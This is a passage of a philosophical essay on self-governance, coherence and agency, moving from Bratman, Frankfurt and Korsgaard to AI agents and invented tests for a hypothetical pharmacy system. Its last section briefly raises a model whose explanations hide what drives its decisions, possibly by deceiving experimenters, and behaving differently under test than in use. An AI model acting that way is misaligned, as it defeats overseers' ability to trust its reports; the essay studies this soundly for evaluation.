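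A judge can simply say that A governs herself more than B. For A and C, he should give all four scores and defend whatever weights he uses. He may also have to accept that A is neither more nor less autonomous than C, nor equally autonomous, just as one career may be neither better nor worse than another, nor equally good.

### Is it always better to be closer to the ideal?

An agent can improve her autonomy score by changing for the worse. Suppose a man values honesty but intends to cheat on his taxes. He can remove the conflict by filing an honest return or by ceasing to care about honesty. Killmister gives neither option priority, since she thinks an agent can autonomously resolve such a conflict by changing either the intention or the value. Mitchell-Yellin doubts this because he doesn't think intentions have authority independently of the agent's values. But even if Killmister is right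 about autonomy, the man becomes a worse person if he stops caring about honesty.

People can also become more coherent by giving up something good. A woman whose research keeps clashing with looking after her father may stop looking after him. Her remaining policies will agree better, but they will cover less of her life, and her father will be alone on weekday evenings.

Endurance can similarly turn into rigidity. Suppose a man has a policy of never lending money to relatives and sticks to it when his sister needs a deposit for urgent surgery. He would score well on effectiveness and endurance. Bratman doesn't want his account to require "implausible rigidity", and a judge can follow him by giving no credit for endurance when the agent saw a conclusive reason to change and ignored it. The man would still get credit, though, if he never saw his sister's illness as a reason at all.

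Improving on one measure while another stays low can be harmful too. A mother may have a policy of never refusing extra work and another of always being home for her son's bedtime. While she keeps both loosely, she manages fairly well. If she became strict about both without resolving the conflict, she would face a crisis every time her manager asked her to stay late.

JoJo, the dictator's son, has terrible aims and would do more harm if he carried out his policies more consistently. Niko Kolodny similarly observes that although a mafioso may show courage in committing a crime, this is no reason for him to commit it. Brunero applies the point to rationality, imagining someone who overcomes weakness of will by finally intending to do something harmful that he wrongly believes he ought to do.

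Frankfurt could reply that these people have gained something good but given up too much for it. He thought wholeheartedness is valuable in itself and that ambivalence, even when it is the best option, is a "necessary evil". Brunero suggests that something can be valuable in itself without being valuable in all conditions. Hedonists sometimes say this about pleasure to avoid counting a sadist's enjoyment as a good. If self-governance works the same way, JoJo gains nothing of value by becoming better at it. This seems more plausible to me than saying that JoJo's victims should find some comfort in how well he governs himself.

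Frankfurt also argued that ambivalence is as irrational as contradictory beliefs, because a divided person pursues her goals less effectively. Brunero grants that she may be less effective but denies that this makes her ambivalence irrational. Promising good grades might be the most effective way for him to get more graduate students into his classes, but he can rationally choose a less effective way because he has other values too. Likewise, a divided person can rationally pursue one goal less single-mindedly because she cares about another.

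### Does self-governance give a reason to be coherent?

The general usefulness of planning can't settle whether there is always some reason to be coherent, even if coherence is sometimes not worth what an agent must give up for it. Bratman's *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance* (2009) argues that self-governance normally gives an agent a reason to follow the norms of coherence in the particular case. Shemmer (2025), in *Synchronic Plan Rationality*, calls such reasons fundamental because their force doesn't derive from the advantages of generally following those norms.

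As Brunero reconstructs it, the argument goes roughly like this.

1. There is normally a reason to govern oneself, provided that one can.
2. To govern oneself on some matter, one must have a place where one stands on it, since in self-governance that is what guides thought and action.
3. Someone who has inconsistent intentions about the matter, or who intends an end but not the means she knows it requires, has no clear place where she stands.
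4. So there is normally a reason not to have such intentions.

Having a place where one stands is part of governing oneself, not a means to it. This is why the reason against intending things one can't do together is supposed to apply each time. That reason leaves open how to restore coherence. The woman with the sick father has such a reason, but it is not in itself a reason to abandon him, because she could cut back her research instead.

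Kieran Setiya's example of a smoker shows why the argument needs the words "provided that one can". The smoker can change neither his intention to smoke nor his belief that smoking requires him to intend to buy a pack. He can become coherent only by forming the intention to buy one, so if he ought to be coherent, it seems that he ought to form that intention. Bratman replies that someone with such a fixed intention normally can't govern himself in this area, so the reason to be coherent doesn't apply. Brunero notes that an intention might be fixed for some other reason. Perhaps someone is secretly ready to stop the smoker from changing his mind, but the smoker never tries to change it. He could then reason his way to buying a pack and seem to govern himself perfectly well, though for a harmful end.

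Brunero's main objections concern the third and fourth steps. In his example, he intends to propose changes to his department's graduate programme and knows that he must first send his colleagues a draft, but he gets distracted and never forms the intention to write it. His intentions are incoherent, but he is furious with himself, believes that he ought to propose the changes, and has policies of giving great weight to improving the programme, so it is perfectly clear where he stands. Bratman reaches the opposite conclusion by looking only at the intentions that clash, and Brunero asks why we should ignore the rest of the person's attitudes. This question is awkward for Bratman because he holds that policies about what to give weight to belong to a person's standpoint.

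Yair Levy also argues that someone can relate to herself in the way Bratman has in mind without being coherent. She might, for example, have a higher-order intention to put up with her own incoherence because she likes to be spontaneous. That would make her attitude to her incoherence clear, but if she has booked Boston and Paris for the same weekend, it wouldn't settle where she is going. Bratman could reply that she still lacks a standpoint on that question. This reply is weaker when everything else about her favours Boston.

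Brunero tentatively suggests that self-governance also requires people to act on their stance, which he failed to do when he neglected his draft. This is a natural addition for anyone who already treats effectiveness as a separate measure. But it means a judge can infer only that something has gone wrong from an incoherent plan, and must then find out whether the agent has no settled view or has one that isn't guiding her.

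Brunero's other objection is that the argument proves too much. A woman would find a career in academic philosophy deeply fulfilling, but she could earn far more in Silicon Valley to give to charities she cares about. She identifies with both concerns and may have no clear standpoint. If lacking a standpoint gives people a weighty reason to change, she has a weighty reason to stop being ambivalent, yet nothing seems wrong with her. Bratman can't easily say that her reason is slight, because he needs the reason to be strong in cases of incoherence, and it is unclear why it should be so much weaker in her case.

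He might say instead that it is a reason for her to settle what to do, which she can do while still ambivalent. Brunero allows that she could decide on philosophy and succeed at it while still having mixed feelings. She does have some reason to make up her mind, if only because the deadline for graduate school is approaching, but it is not obvious that this reason has anything to do with governing herself.

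## What remains when an agent falls short

If the deadline for graduate school passes and the woman still hasn't chosen between philosophy and Silicon Valley, she has governed herself less well on that question than she might have. But in the meantime she has gone to work, paid her rent and read a good deal about both careers, and it would be odd to deny that she was acting when she did these things. To find out how much of an agent's activity depends on self-governance, we can imagine a creature that has none and then add capacities to it.

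### Building an agent in layers

Paul Grice, a philosopher best known for his work on language, proposed this method in the 1970s. He imagined a designer equipping a series of creatures for increasingly demanding conditions. Each type keeps the abilities of the one before and gains something new. We can then compare the creatures with actual animals and people, and revise the design where it fits badly. In *Valuing and the Will*, Bratman uses the method to work up from a creature that acts on its strongest desire to one that has policies about its own desires. The simplified version below has five stages and is set on an invented island with cold winters.

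The first creature has beliefs and desires, and does whatever it most wants at the moment. When it is hungry it looks for nuts, and when it is more thirsty than hungry it goes to the stream. It can be clever about this, cracking the shells with a stone and remembering which trees are bare. But it will eat a fruit that smells good enough, even if the same kind made it ill last week.

The second creature can deliberate. It remembers the stomach ache, imagines having it again, and then wants the fruit less. Its desires are now a better guide to what will satisfy it, although it still decides only what to do next.

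The third creature can use plans to settle today what it will do in autumn. To have a hut before the snow comes, it must cut poles in summer and leave them to dry. The second creature might never finish a hut, because on most summer days something else appeals to it more than cutting poles. Plans also help creatures cooperate, as Gaitán Torres notes, because others can form expectations about what a planner will do.

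The fourth creature has policies. It always stores a third of what it gathers, so it doesn't have to decide each time, and it knows what to do with a kind of mushroom it has never found.

Some of the fallen fruit has fermented, and the fifth creature has come to crave it. The fourth creature could have adopted a policy of never eating fermented fruit, but the craving might still have influenced where it built its hut and which path it took home. The fifth has a policy of giving the craving no weight in any of these decisions. It is the only one of the five that can govern itself as Bratman's model describes.

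If we remove the layers one by one from the top, the creature still pursues goals at every stage. Without policies about its desires, it still stores food. Without any policies, it can still build a hut. Without plans, it still avoids what makes it ill, and without deliberation, it still finds nuts. The higher layers depend on the lower ones, since a policy about desires is a kind of policy and a policy is a kind of intention. But each removal narrows the range of goals the creature can pursue. The first creature can look for shelter when snow falls, but it can't plan in June to have a hut by November.

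The series shows only that such creatures are possible. A person who loses the ability to plan may be worse off than a creature that never had it. For example, if a man has always relied on shopping lists to feed himself and a stroke takes away his ability to plan, he may be less able to feed himself than a squirrel is.

Actual agents do seem to occupy the lower stages, however. Asarnow, in *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, suggests that small children, many non-human animals and adults with certain neurological disorders pursue goals over fairly short periods without having intentions in Bratman's sense. They may still have memories, expectations and an idea of themselves as lasting through time. Asarnow also builds a series of creatures, and uses it to argue that agents without plans can act together if they want to and understand enough about each other's minds. Two of them might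 carry a log, each watching the other and adjusting its grip. For Asarnow, this would be as much a shared action as two planners carrying a log, though the non-planners couldn't agree to fetch another one tomorrow.

An agent could also lose the layers in a different order from Bratman's. Lenman (2009), in *The Politics of the Self*, imagines creatures that have attitudes at each moment but are indifferent to their attitudes at any other moment. Such a creature could presumably have no plans and still take sides among its present desires, for example by wishing that envy weren't moving it now.

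### Frankfurt's spider

Frankfurt reached a similar conclusion about action itself in "The Problem of Action" (1978). A spider walking across a table is doing something, but it isn't if a boy ties strings to its legs and pulls them to make the legs move in the same pattern. The difference, according to Frankfurt, is that the walking spider guides its own movements.

Guidance takes more than a purpose. A woman's pupils widen when the light fades, and this serves a purpose, but a mechanism in her body controls it and she doesn't. But guidance doesn't require constant effort. A driver who lets his car coast downhill is still guiding it as long as he is ready to brake or steer.

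The spider presumably has no view about which of its desires should move it, so it is a wanton in Frankfurt's sense, but it still acts. Some philosophers doubt that a category including both insects and adult humans is much use in a theory of agency. But it helps a judge avoid treating evidence that an agent fails to govern itself as evidence that its movements merely happen to it, as they do to the spider on strings.

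### Valuing without planning

Valuing comes late in Bratman's series because, on his account, it requires a suitable policy, and the first three creatures have none. Agnieszka Jaworska's work on Alzheimer's disease suggests that people can keep valuing things after losing the ability to plan.

Jaworska was answering the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought that carers should follow the wishes a person expressed before she developed dementia, even if she now wants something different. Dworkin distinguished a person's interest in pleasant experiences from her *critical interests*, which concern what she thinks makes her life good. He held that people with serious dementia can no longer form critical interests because they have lost their sense of their lives as a whole. *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (Jaworska 1999) disputes this. *Who decides now?* (2025), an article in the student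 newspaper The Justice, explains that on her view someone can value a thing by caring about it in a sustained and meaningful way. People with dementia may do this without understanding their lives as a whole, and may even come to value new things.

One of her examples is Dr B., a retired academic with Alzheimer's disease whom the psychologist Steven Sabat interviewed at a day centre. Dr B. dismissed the centre's group activities as "filler", but he cared a great deal about helping with Sabat's research, which he considered real scientific work. He could not have designed a study himself, but he thought the research was worth doing and felt that taking part reflected well on him. This goes beyond liking the research, because someone who merely enjoys an activity, such as bingo, needn't think less of himself if he stops enjoying it.

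In another of Jaworska's cases, a man with dementia values his grandchildren's financial security but doesn't see that buying the new truck he badly wants would put it at risk. Jaworska thinks the core of autonomy is deciding what matters, and that carers can help work out the means. So a daughter who talks her father out of the truck for the grandchildren's sake may be helping him live by his own values. She would not be doing that if she objected only because she thought a truck was a silly thing for an old man to want.

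Bratman could respond that Dr B. still has a policy, formed decades ago, of giving weight to research, and has lost only the ability to work out how to follow it. This is plausible for old values, but much less so for values that a patient acquires after she has stopped planning. Or Bratman could accept that there is more than one way to value something. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Structures of Agency* recommends a similar move on other grounds. It suggests that Bratman expects a single structure to explain valuing, reflection and self-governance, when several might be at work. The second response seems better, and it fits the concessions Bratman has already made.

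Hirsch (2023) counts patients in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease, along with young children, as "marginal agents". They don't meet the usual requirements for autonomy, but Hirsch thinks some of them are capable of what she calls pre-forms of autonomy, which express what is important to them and differ from mere desires. It may still be hard to tell what a patient values from what she merely wants, especially when acting on her values would burden the person judging. The same capacity can't be assumed in patients in the late stages. A judge who finds that a patient can't plan should therefore still try to find out what she cares about, without assuming that there will be an answer.

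### Is a divided agent's action defective?

Christine Korsgaard would object to separating action from self-government in this way. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she argues that a movement is someone's action only if it comes from her as a whole and not from some force at work in her. A human being can step back from any impulse and ask whether to act on it. Until she answers, nothing unifies her. She answers by adopting a principle, and so makes herself into the agent who acts, which Korsgaard calls self-constitution. If she remains divided, what she does is defective as an action.

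This doesn't exclude the spider. Korsgaard thinks an animal's instincts determine how it responds to what it perceives, so it is already unified enough to act. Fyfe's *Constructing Our Moral World* (2023) defends a theory inspired by Korsgaard's on which every living organism is an agent. Korsgaard disagrees with the layered picture about creatures that reflect. She thinks reflection removes the unity that instinct provided, and a person has to replace it herself, so a human being whose highest layer fails doesn't simply go back to being a well-functioning animal.

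Korsgaard's own example is Jeremy, a student who sits down one evening to study for an exam. He feels restless and goes for a walk. He passes a bookshop and goes in to look at a book, but before he finds it he meets a friend, who invites him to a bar. The noise there gives him a headache, so he goes home before having his beer, and his head hurts too much for him to study. He follows one impulse after another and accomplishes nothing.

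Korsgaard can still account for bad action because she thinks something can be more or less of an action. Otherwise, if only a unified person acts, and good principles are what unify her, a thief wouldn't act at all and nobody could blame him. A house with a leaking roof is a bad house, because houses are for shelter, but it is still a house. Its builder was building a house badly, not succeeding at some other activity. In the same way, a thief is trying to constitute himself as the author of what he does, and he does this badly because of the principle he acts on. Following Plato's comparison of the soul to a city, Korsgaard describes a series of worsening constitutions that ends in the tyrannical soul, where a single appetite rules everything else.

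Jeremy's evening supports Korsgaard, because each thing he does spoils the one before. The defect is harder to see when one appetite rules efficiently, as in an unwilling addict who is good at finding dealers. We can call his action defective because he is divided against it, but this is close to what Bratman means when he says that the addict doesn't govern himself. The disagreement is more than verbal because Korsgaard also claims that the addict has failed by a standard that applies to him just because he acts, whatever he cares about.

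### Why not be a "shmagent"?

Korsgaard's claim is part of a wider strategy that derives standards for practical thought from the nature of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* sets out the argument. Practical reasoning is figuring out what to do, and doing something is acting, so the forms of practical reasoning should follow from the structure of action.

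Korsgaard hopes to reach morality by this route. In Fyfe's reconstruction, an agent must regard the ends she freely chooses as good. They weren't already good before she chose them, so she must think that her choosing them makes them good. But if her choices can make ends good, so can everyone else's, and she is committed to respecting their choices too. Fyfe applies this to Mike, a well-off IT professional who pretends to be a fireman to get a free haircut from a nearly bankrupt barber. If the argument works, Mike violates a commitment that he takes on whenever he acts. Fyfe thinks the weakest step is the one from the agent's own choices to everyone's.

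David Enoch's objection in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006) would apply even if every step succeeded. Suppose that acting does commit a person to constituting himself well. Mike can still say that he isn't interested in being an agent. He would be happy to be a *shmagent*, something very like an agent but without that commitment, and to get his haircut by a "shmaction". Calling him a defective agent gives him no reason to change unless he has a reason to be an agent. Similarly, the aim of chess is checkmate, but that gives someone a reason to pursue it only if he has a reason to play.

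The main reply is that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. In "Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency" (2009), Luca Ferrero points out that a person can stop playing chess and consider whether to start again, but can't do the same with agency, because considering whether to be an agent means weighing reasons, which is something agents do. So Mike can't ask his question from outside agency. Enoch has answered that being unable to leave a game doesn't give anyone a reason to care about its aim. A prisoner whose guards made him play chess every day could still wonder why he should try to win.

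Ferrero's reply is strongest when being an agent requires very little. Anyone who asks Enoch's question must be able to weigh reasons, but needn't be unified or self-governed. Jeremy could ask it on his way home with a headache. So even if some sort of agency is inescapable, we would need a further argument to show that the unity Korsgaard has in mind is inescapable too. The debate doesn't concern the squirrel, which gathers nuts without asking why it should. If Korsgaard is right, Jeremy failed by a standard that binds him, though he may have no reason to mind if Enoch is right. Neither view gives a judge grounds for saying that a divided person did nothing, since Jeremy still went to the bookshop.

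### What a low verdict licenses

If a judge finds that someone governs herself poorly, he can expect her actions to depend more on her surroundings and on whichever desire happens to be strong. He should rely less on what she says she will do next month. It also makes sense to look for help that would let her follow her own values, as the daughter did with the truck. But people tend to draw several other conclusions that don't follow.

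An agent who falls short of ideal autonomy can still have goals. Suppose a woman in the middle stages of dementia puts on her coat every afternoon at three to collect her children from school, though her children are in their fifties. She couldn't plan a trip to the shops, but she waits until the nurse at the desk has turned away before she tries the garden door. She has a goal and pursues it with some cunning, and staff who assumed she had none would not expect her to slip out.

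People who govern themselves badly can still be very good at getting things done. A salesman may despise his need to beat his colleagues and have a sincere policy of leaving the best leads to the younger ones. Every month he gives in to the need, and he has had the highest sales in the company for three years. His policy is ineffective, but it would be a mistake to infer from his inner conflict that he is ineffective at selling.

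A disorganised person can still be dangerous. Suppose a driver's policy is to ignore rudeness on the road, but he forgets it as soon as anyone cuts in front of him. One evening he follows another car off the motorway and forces it into a ditch, which takes no planning and only a few minutes of anger. His failure to govern himself is part of what makes him dangerous, because each morning he sincerely resolves to stay calm, and the resolution makes no difference.

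Judging that someone governed herself badly does not excuse her. A woman has promised to drive a friend to hospital at seven in the morning for chemotherapy. At a party the night before, she thinks she ought to leave by eleven, but she stays until four and sleeps through her alarm. She was weak-willed, so she governed herself badly that night, but her friend is still right to blame her, because she knew what she had promised and could have gone home.

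Some views of personal identity would make this blame hard to justify. In a chapter that Ferrero summarises, Marya Schechtman discusses the idea that people are responsible only for what they did under a stable set of motives. If so, the woman might not be responsible, since she wavered all evening about whether to leave. Schechtman considers a less demanding alternative, on which agency, identity and responsibility remain connected but each comes in degrees.

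That alternative fits the range of cases better. If the woman at the garden door knocked a nurse over on her way out, hardly anyone would blame her, although she and the woman at the party both fell well short of governing themselves. The woman at the door can't grasp that her children have grown up, whereas the woman at the party understood everything that mattered. So before deciding whether to blame someone, a judge has to ask what she was able to understand and whether she could have acted on it, neither of which can be read off her scores for coherence and endurance.

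## Applying the tests to artificial systems

The woman at the garden door pursued her goal with some cunning but hardly governed herself. The same can be true of a machine, yet many people who build or regulate machines would call it autonomous, because they use the word for a system that works without human involvement. A judge therefore can't tell whether a system governs itself from a product description that calls it "autonomous", because the word describes only how it is supervised.

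### Working alone and governing oneself

Two hypothetical systems show how much these meanings differ. The first runs a greenhouse for a year without human intervention, opening vents, ordering fertiliser and changing suppliers when prices rise. It always takes the action that scores highest on a formula its maker wrote, and no part of it evaluates which of its aims should count.

Suppose that one system runs a greenhouse and another checks prescriptions in a hospital pharmacy, where a pharmacist must approve everything it sends. The pharmacy system has an inclination to agree with whichever doctor is asking, and a standing policy of giving that inclination no weight. The policy shapes its advice, fits its other policies, lasts from month to month and can be revised in light of good evidence. An engineer would rate the greenhouse system as highly autonomous and the pharmacy system as barely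 autonomous, but on Bratman's account only the pharmacy system has a claim to govern itself. The example assumes that the pharmacy system has states that deserve names like "inclination" and "policy", and whether any real machine does is a further question.

The engineering sense of autonomy dominates recent writing on AI agents, which are programs that pursue tasks by taking actions. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They adapt a scale for self-driving cars, and at its lowest level a system can do only what is dictated by its principal, the person or people it works for. This approach suits their aim of working out how much oversight different systems need. In a footnote, they also acknowledge the tradition that treats autonomy as self-government. They describe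 people who reflect on their stress eating and adopt "self-governing policies" about it, and explain that their own account doesn't require mental states like ours.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as something a developer can set. They keep the model, the tools and the request the same and vary only the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. In their example, the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy. As an operator, she plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. As a consultant, she gives her views when asked, while the agent plans and carries out the research. Moving the system from one level to another need not change any of its policies, so it need not make the system more self-governing, just as a junior doctor doesn't start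 governing herself on the day her hospital stops countersigning her prescriptions.

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton 2025) lists seven capacities that agents have in varying degrees: representing the world, pursuing goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning and autonomy. Autonomy is the capacity to exercise the other six more or less without outside control. A separate list of what more sophisticated agents can do includes self-reflection and self-regulation in light of norms, which are much closer to Bratman's subject.

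Chai and Railton also connect autonomy with learning. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, reached championship level by playing against itself, and its developers reported that it improved as they removed human input. The program became independent of human teachers, but its aim of winning never changed. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Chai and Railton say that humans still set most of the goals of AI agents. This doesn't by itself rule out self-governance, since a nurse can govern herself while her ward manager decides which patients she sees.

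A third usage resembles the political sense of autonomy. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls an agent autonomous if nobody holds a mandate over it, meaning a revocable authorisation to act on someone's behalf. By this standard, a program that plays games against itself is autonomous and a coding agent working for a developer isn't, however long it runs unsupervised. We can use this standard to determine who is entitled to direct a system, but not whether anything in the system directs it.

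### Programs with intentions

Some computer scientists set out to build self-government in the philosophical sense. In *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government*, Doyle (1987, revised 1988) describes an agent that reflects on its circumstances, abilities and limits, and uses the results to guide its reasoning and its outward actions. He treats the agent's state at any moment as a set of beliefs, desires and intentions, any of which the agent may revise.

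Doyle distinguishes deliberate from wanton action in such an agent. In deliberate action, the agent repeatedly selects an intention, selects a method and carries it out. In wanton action, it selects a desire and then an action that might satisfy it. Frankfurt uses "wanton" differently. His wanton may still make plans, so an agent that acts deliberately in Doyle's sense can be a wanton in Frankfurt's.

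Other parts of the design come closer to letting the agent take sides among its own desires. When its preferences conflict, it can discard some of them by using preferences about preferences. It also has standing intentions, which Doyle calls policies, and some concern its own mental structure. He cites Frankfurt's theory of the person and says that attitudes towards one's own attitudes form "the backbone of rational self-government".

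Doyle's agent regulates itself mainly to save effort. In one of his examples, a man packing his car for work has to choose between assuming that it will start and checking the engine first. Let *p* be the probability that the car works, *c* the effort of packing and starting it, and *C* the much larger effort of the check. Assuming that the car works has a higher expected value than doubting it by *pC* − *c*, so he should make the assumption whenever *pC* is greater than *c*. If packing and starting the car takes 2 minutes and the check takes 30 (the figures are invented), he should assume that it works as long as the probability is above 1 in 15. An agent that reasons like this has a reason for what it provisionally believes.

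The theory is less help in judging whether a policy is effective. Doyle calls a state "satisfying" if it obeys every rule about the agent's own structure that the state itself contains, and he assumes that every state the agent can be in is satisfying. An agent in the theory therefore can't break such a rule while it has it, but someone judging a real machine would need to find out whether the machine can. The theory also doesn't explain what gives a rule agential authority. Doyle raises a related question when he imagines agents asking whose values they should use to direct their own development. He answers that they use the values they have inherited or adopted, and adds that they may then ask why they should have these values and not others.

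Ferreira recounts how Bratman's theory of intention reached computing through the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture. For example, a BDI robot that delivers meals in a hospital would have a library of plans given to it by its programmers. On each cycle, it would list the plans that fit recent events, choose among them, add the chosen ones to its intentions and carry out a step. It would then check for new events and drop any intentions that had failed or become impossible.

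Once the robot has set off for the third floor, it doesn't reconsider the whole schedule at every corner. A step in one plan can call up another plan, so the robot can leave the choice of lift until it gets there. It has a simple form of the stability and partial planning that Bratman describes. Every step in the cycle is ordinary computation, so a system can have both without a little person inside.

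| Layer | Rational self-government (1988) | Standard BDI program |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on beliefs and desires | Yes | Yes |
| Deliberating | Yes, including about its own preferences | Yes, among the plans in its library |
| Planning ahead | Yes | It follows and combines plans that programmers wrote |
| Policies | Yes, as standing intentions | In part, as general rules in the library |
| Policies about its own desires | Yes, in outline | No |

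The last row matters most here. Suppose the robot delivers to the nearest wards first because its selection rule favours short trips, and patients at the far end of the building get cold soup. Its programmers can change the rule, but the robot can't adopt a policy of discounting its tendency to favour short trips, because it has no attitude towards that tendency. The standard architecture also has no mechanism for learning from experience. Programmers have extended it in several ways, for example by adding obligations, and could add policies about desires too. But the standard program belongs with the third of the five creatures on the island, the planner, though it shares a little with the fourth.

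### Language models as agents

A BDI robot depends on plans that people wrote in advance. A large language model, a program trained to predict how a text continues, can write a new plan when asked. Developers can also connect it to tools such as a web browser or a robotic arm. Philosophers disagree about whether the resulting system is an agent at all.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a threshold for artificial agency. In their model, the history an agent can draw on, its repertoire of possible behaviour, and its environment always influence its actions and goals, which in turn change all three. An agent can also form new goals of its own. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to open food with a stone may start trying to crack open anything it finds.

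They concluded that the language models of the time fell short, but discussed two systems that came close in different ways. One, Coscientist, received a written request to carry out a chemical reaction with the available reagents. It searched the web for suitable conditions and ran the reaction in a real laboratory. They still thought it was more like a tool, because people had prepared it for a type of task and it had no individual history that shaped its goals.

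The other system came from Park and colleagues, who in 2023 filled a simulated town with characters controlled by a language model. Each character began with a paragraph about its identity, made plans and kept a record of what happened to it, and the record influenced its later plans. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think that, within the simulation, these characters fit their model, although Park and colleagues compared them to animated Disney characters and denied that they had genuine agency.

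The characters also made memory errors that matter for self-governance over time. They sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or only part of one, and sometimes recalled events that had never happened. A character that falsely remembers making a decision in the morning may behave consistently all afternoon, but it isn't carrying out a decision it made. These errors don't show whether the characters had policies about their own motives, and the study, as van Lier and Muñoz-Gil describe it, was not about that question.

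Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil distinguish three kinds of autonomy. A self-driven system keeps going without human feedback, an authentic one acts in ways that reflect what it has learned as an individual, and a self-governing one follows rules it has made for itself. They model authenticity and set self-governance aside because they think it requires some form of consciousness. None of Bratman's conditions on self-governing policies mentions consciousness, so anyone who applies his model to machines would need a separate argument for requiring it.

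Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, prefers a profile to a threshold and deliberately defines its dimensions without reference to consciousness. There are five:

- Goal-directedness: the system aims for certain states in many different situations. Dung thinks it has a goal in this minimal sense if attributing the goal helps us to predict or understand its behaviour.
- Autonomy: it can start and continue acting without someone's deliberate intervention. It has more autonomy if it relies on learning more than on what its designer built in.
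- Efficacy: it affects the world without needing someone else to act for it.
- Planning: it can make decisions that depend on one another over a long period.
- Intentionality: it acts for reasons. Having beliefs, and being able to reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them, is enough for this.

Self-governance in the sense used here would fall mostly under intentionality, and hardly at all under the dimension that Dung calls autonomy. The greenhouse system scores well on autonomy and efficacy but has no intentionality. The pharmacy system has little efficacy but might have a good deal of intentionality. Dung would say that one system has more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some, so neither of these systems has more agency overall than the other.

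Dung judged that a language model on its own lacks autonomy and efficacy, because it starts only when prompted and produces only text. That judgment doesn't apply to many current agents. Ferreira describes systems that call tools, revise their plans and continue until they judge a task complete, though a request, an event or a schedule usually still starts them. These systems rank higher than such a model on autonomy, efficacy and planning, but this doesn't show that they endorse or reject their own reasons.

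### Is a written principle a policy?

Developers can give a language model a principle by placing it in the text the model receives before each conversation, or by training the model until its answers conform to the principle. Suppose the pharmacy system runs on a language model, and its developers have instructed it to ignore a doctor's annoyance when it checks a dose. A judge has to decide whether the system now has a policy of ignoring annoyance.

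There are good reasons to take the idea seriously. The principle is general and concerns what should count in deliberation. Bratman's account explains self-governance by what attitudes do, so a state that functioned as a policy would be hard to exclude just because it was in a machine. Dung's minimal standard for having goals also places little restriction on what a system is made of. Other people put the principle there, but this is no more decisive than it is with a child's first policies.

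But a system can produce a sentence that doesn't govern its behavior. Dung mentions research in which language models, in some contexts, produced text describing intentions to seek power. If that text doesn't prove that a model intends to seek power, a model's statement that it ignores annoyance doesn't prove that it has a policy of doing so.

Training can make a system's conduct conform more reliably, but the result may be closer to a habit than to a policy. Dung distinguishes goal-directed control, in which a system represents the value of outcomes and works out which action will bring about a good one, from habitual control, in which it has learned only which actions tend to be rewarded. Psychologists test for habits in animals by making a reward worthless. If a rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, the pressing is probably a habit. A judge could test the pharmacy system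 in a similar way. Suppose it always warns patients taking a certain drug about grapefruit juice, and the manufacturer then changes the drug so that juice is harmless. If the system accepts this and uses the fact correctly elsewhere but still prints the warning, the warning looks like a habit.

It also matters how the principle takes effect. If the model keeps drafting advice that gives in to angry doctors and a separate filter blocks those drafts, the hospital gets the conduct it wants, but the filter restrains the model as the ropes restrained Ulysses at the mast. One could reply that the filter is part of the system, as a person's conscience is part of her. That reply is more plausible if a blocked draft changes how the system reasons about the next case.

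Finally, the judge has to know whose policy it would be. In the simulated town, one language model produced the conduct of many characters with different plans, so a policy about how to treat the neighbours might belong to one character and not to the model as a whole. People running the simulation could also change a character's instructions directly by addressing it as its "inner voice", which is easier than the method Beth's dean used. If the pharmacy's principle disappears whenever someone deletes a line of text, the best candidate for having the policy is the whole arrangement of model, instructions and stored records. The judge should specify this before applying the tests, because the model alone might fail tests that the arrangement passes.

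### From measurements to verdicts

The philosophical accounts classify systems mainly by how they work and what they can do. Ferreira presents a theory and reports no empirical results. Dung argues that all five dimensions can be studied empirically, and suggests examining a system's verbal reasoning and internal representations to learn whether it can reflect on its reasons. The three designs below apply this idea to the pharmacy system, using invented numbers. Each design measures something narrower than self-governance.

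The first test is for coherence. An experimenter asks the system to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as a faster service, fewer errors and happier doctors, and repeats each choice 100 times with the wording and order changed. If the system picks fewer errors over a faster service 90 times, a faster service over happier doctors 85 times, and fewer errors over happier doctors 93 times, its answers form a consistent ranking. But the squirrel may rank nuts, water and sleep just as consistently, and a consistent ranking doesn't include any view about which preferences should count. Answers to a questionnaire also don't show what the system would do with a real prescription.

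The second test concerns persistence. The experimenter gives the system a goal at the start of a task lasting several days and adds distractions. In one version, the original instruction stays in the text that the model receives at every step. In the other, it drops out after the first day, and only the system's own notes remain. Suppose the system is still pursuing the goal at the end in 95 of 100 runs with the instruction and in 40 of 100 without it. The higher figure shows that the system follows a goal when constantly reminded of it. The lower figure is better evidence of whether its earlier decisions carry forward. Relying on notes isn't a failing in itself, since people rely on diaries. The experimenter should also include runs in which new information makes the goal pointless, because a system that carried on regardless would score 100 for persistence merely by being rigid.

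The third test compares what the system reports with what affects its decisions. Suppose the system says that it ignores a doctor's rank. The experimenter submits 100 doubtful prescriptions twice, once under a consultant's name and once under a junior doctor's. The system approves 70 of the consultant's and 40 of the junior's, and mentions rank in only 5 of its 200 explanations. Rank has raised approvals by 30 percentage points, but the system rarely mentioned it in its explanations. This is good evidence that any policy of ignoring rank is at best partly effective. The reports may be wrong because the system has no access to what influenced it, or because it is deceiving the experimenter, and the result doesn't show which. Dung treats deception as an exception to the rule that a system's independence shows in its behaviour, so a judge can't assume that a system behaves in a test as it does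 on the ward.

If the approvals had been equal, the report would have been accurate about rank but untested on everything else. Since they were unequal, the experimenter could show the system the figures and submit another 100 pairs. If the gap disappears, she should repeat the test in a new conversation, because the correction may not last beyond the conversation in which it was made.
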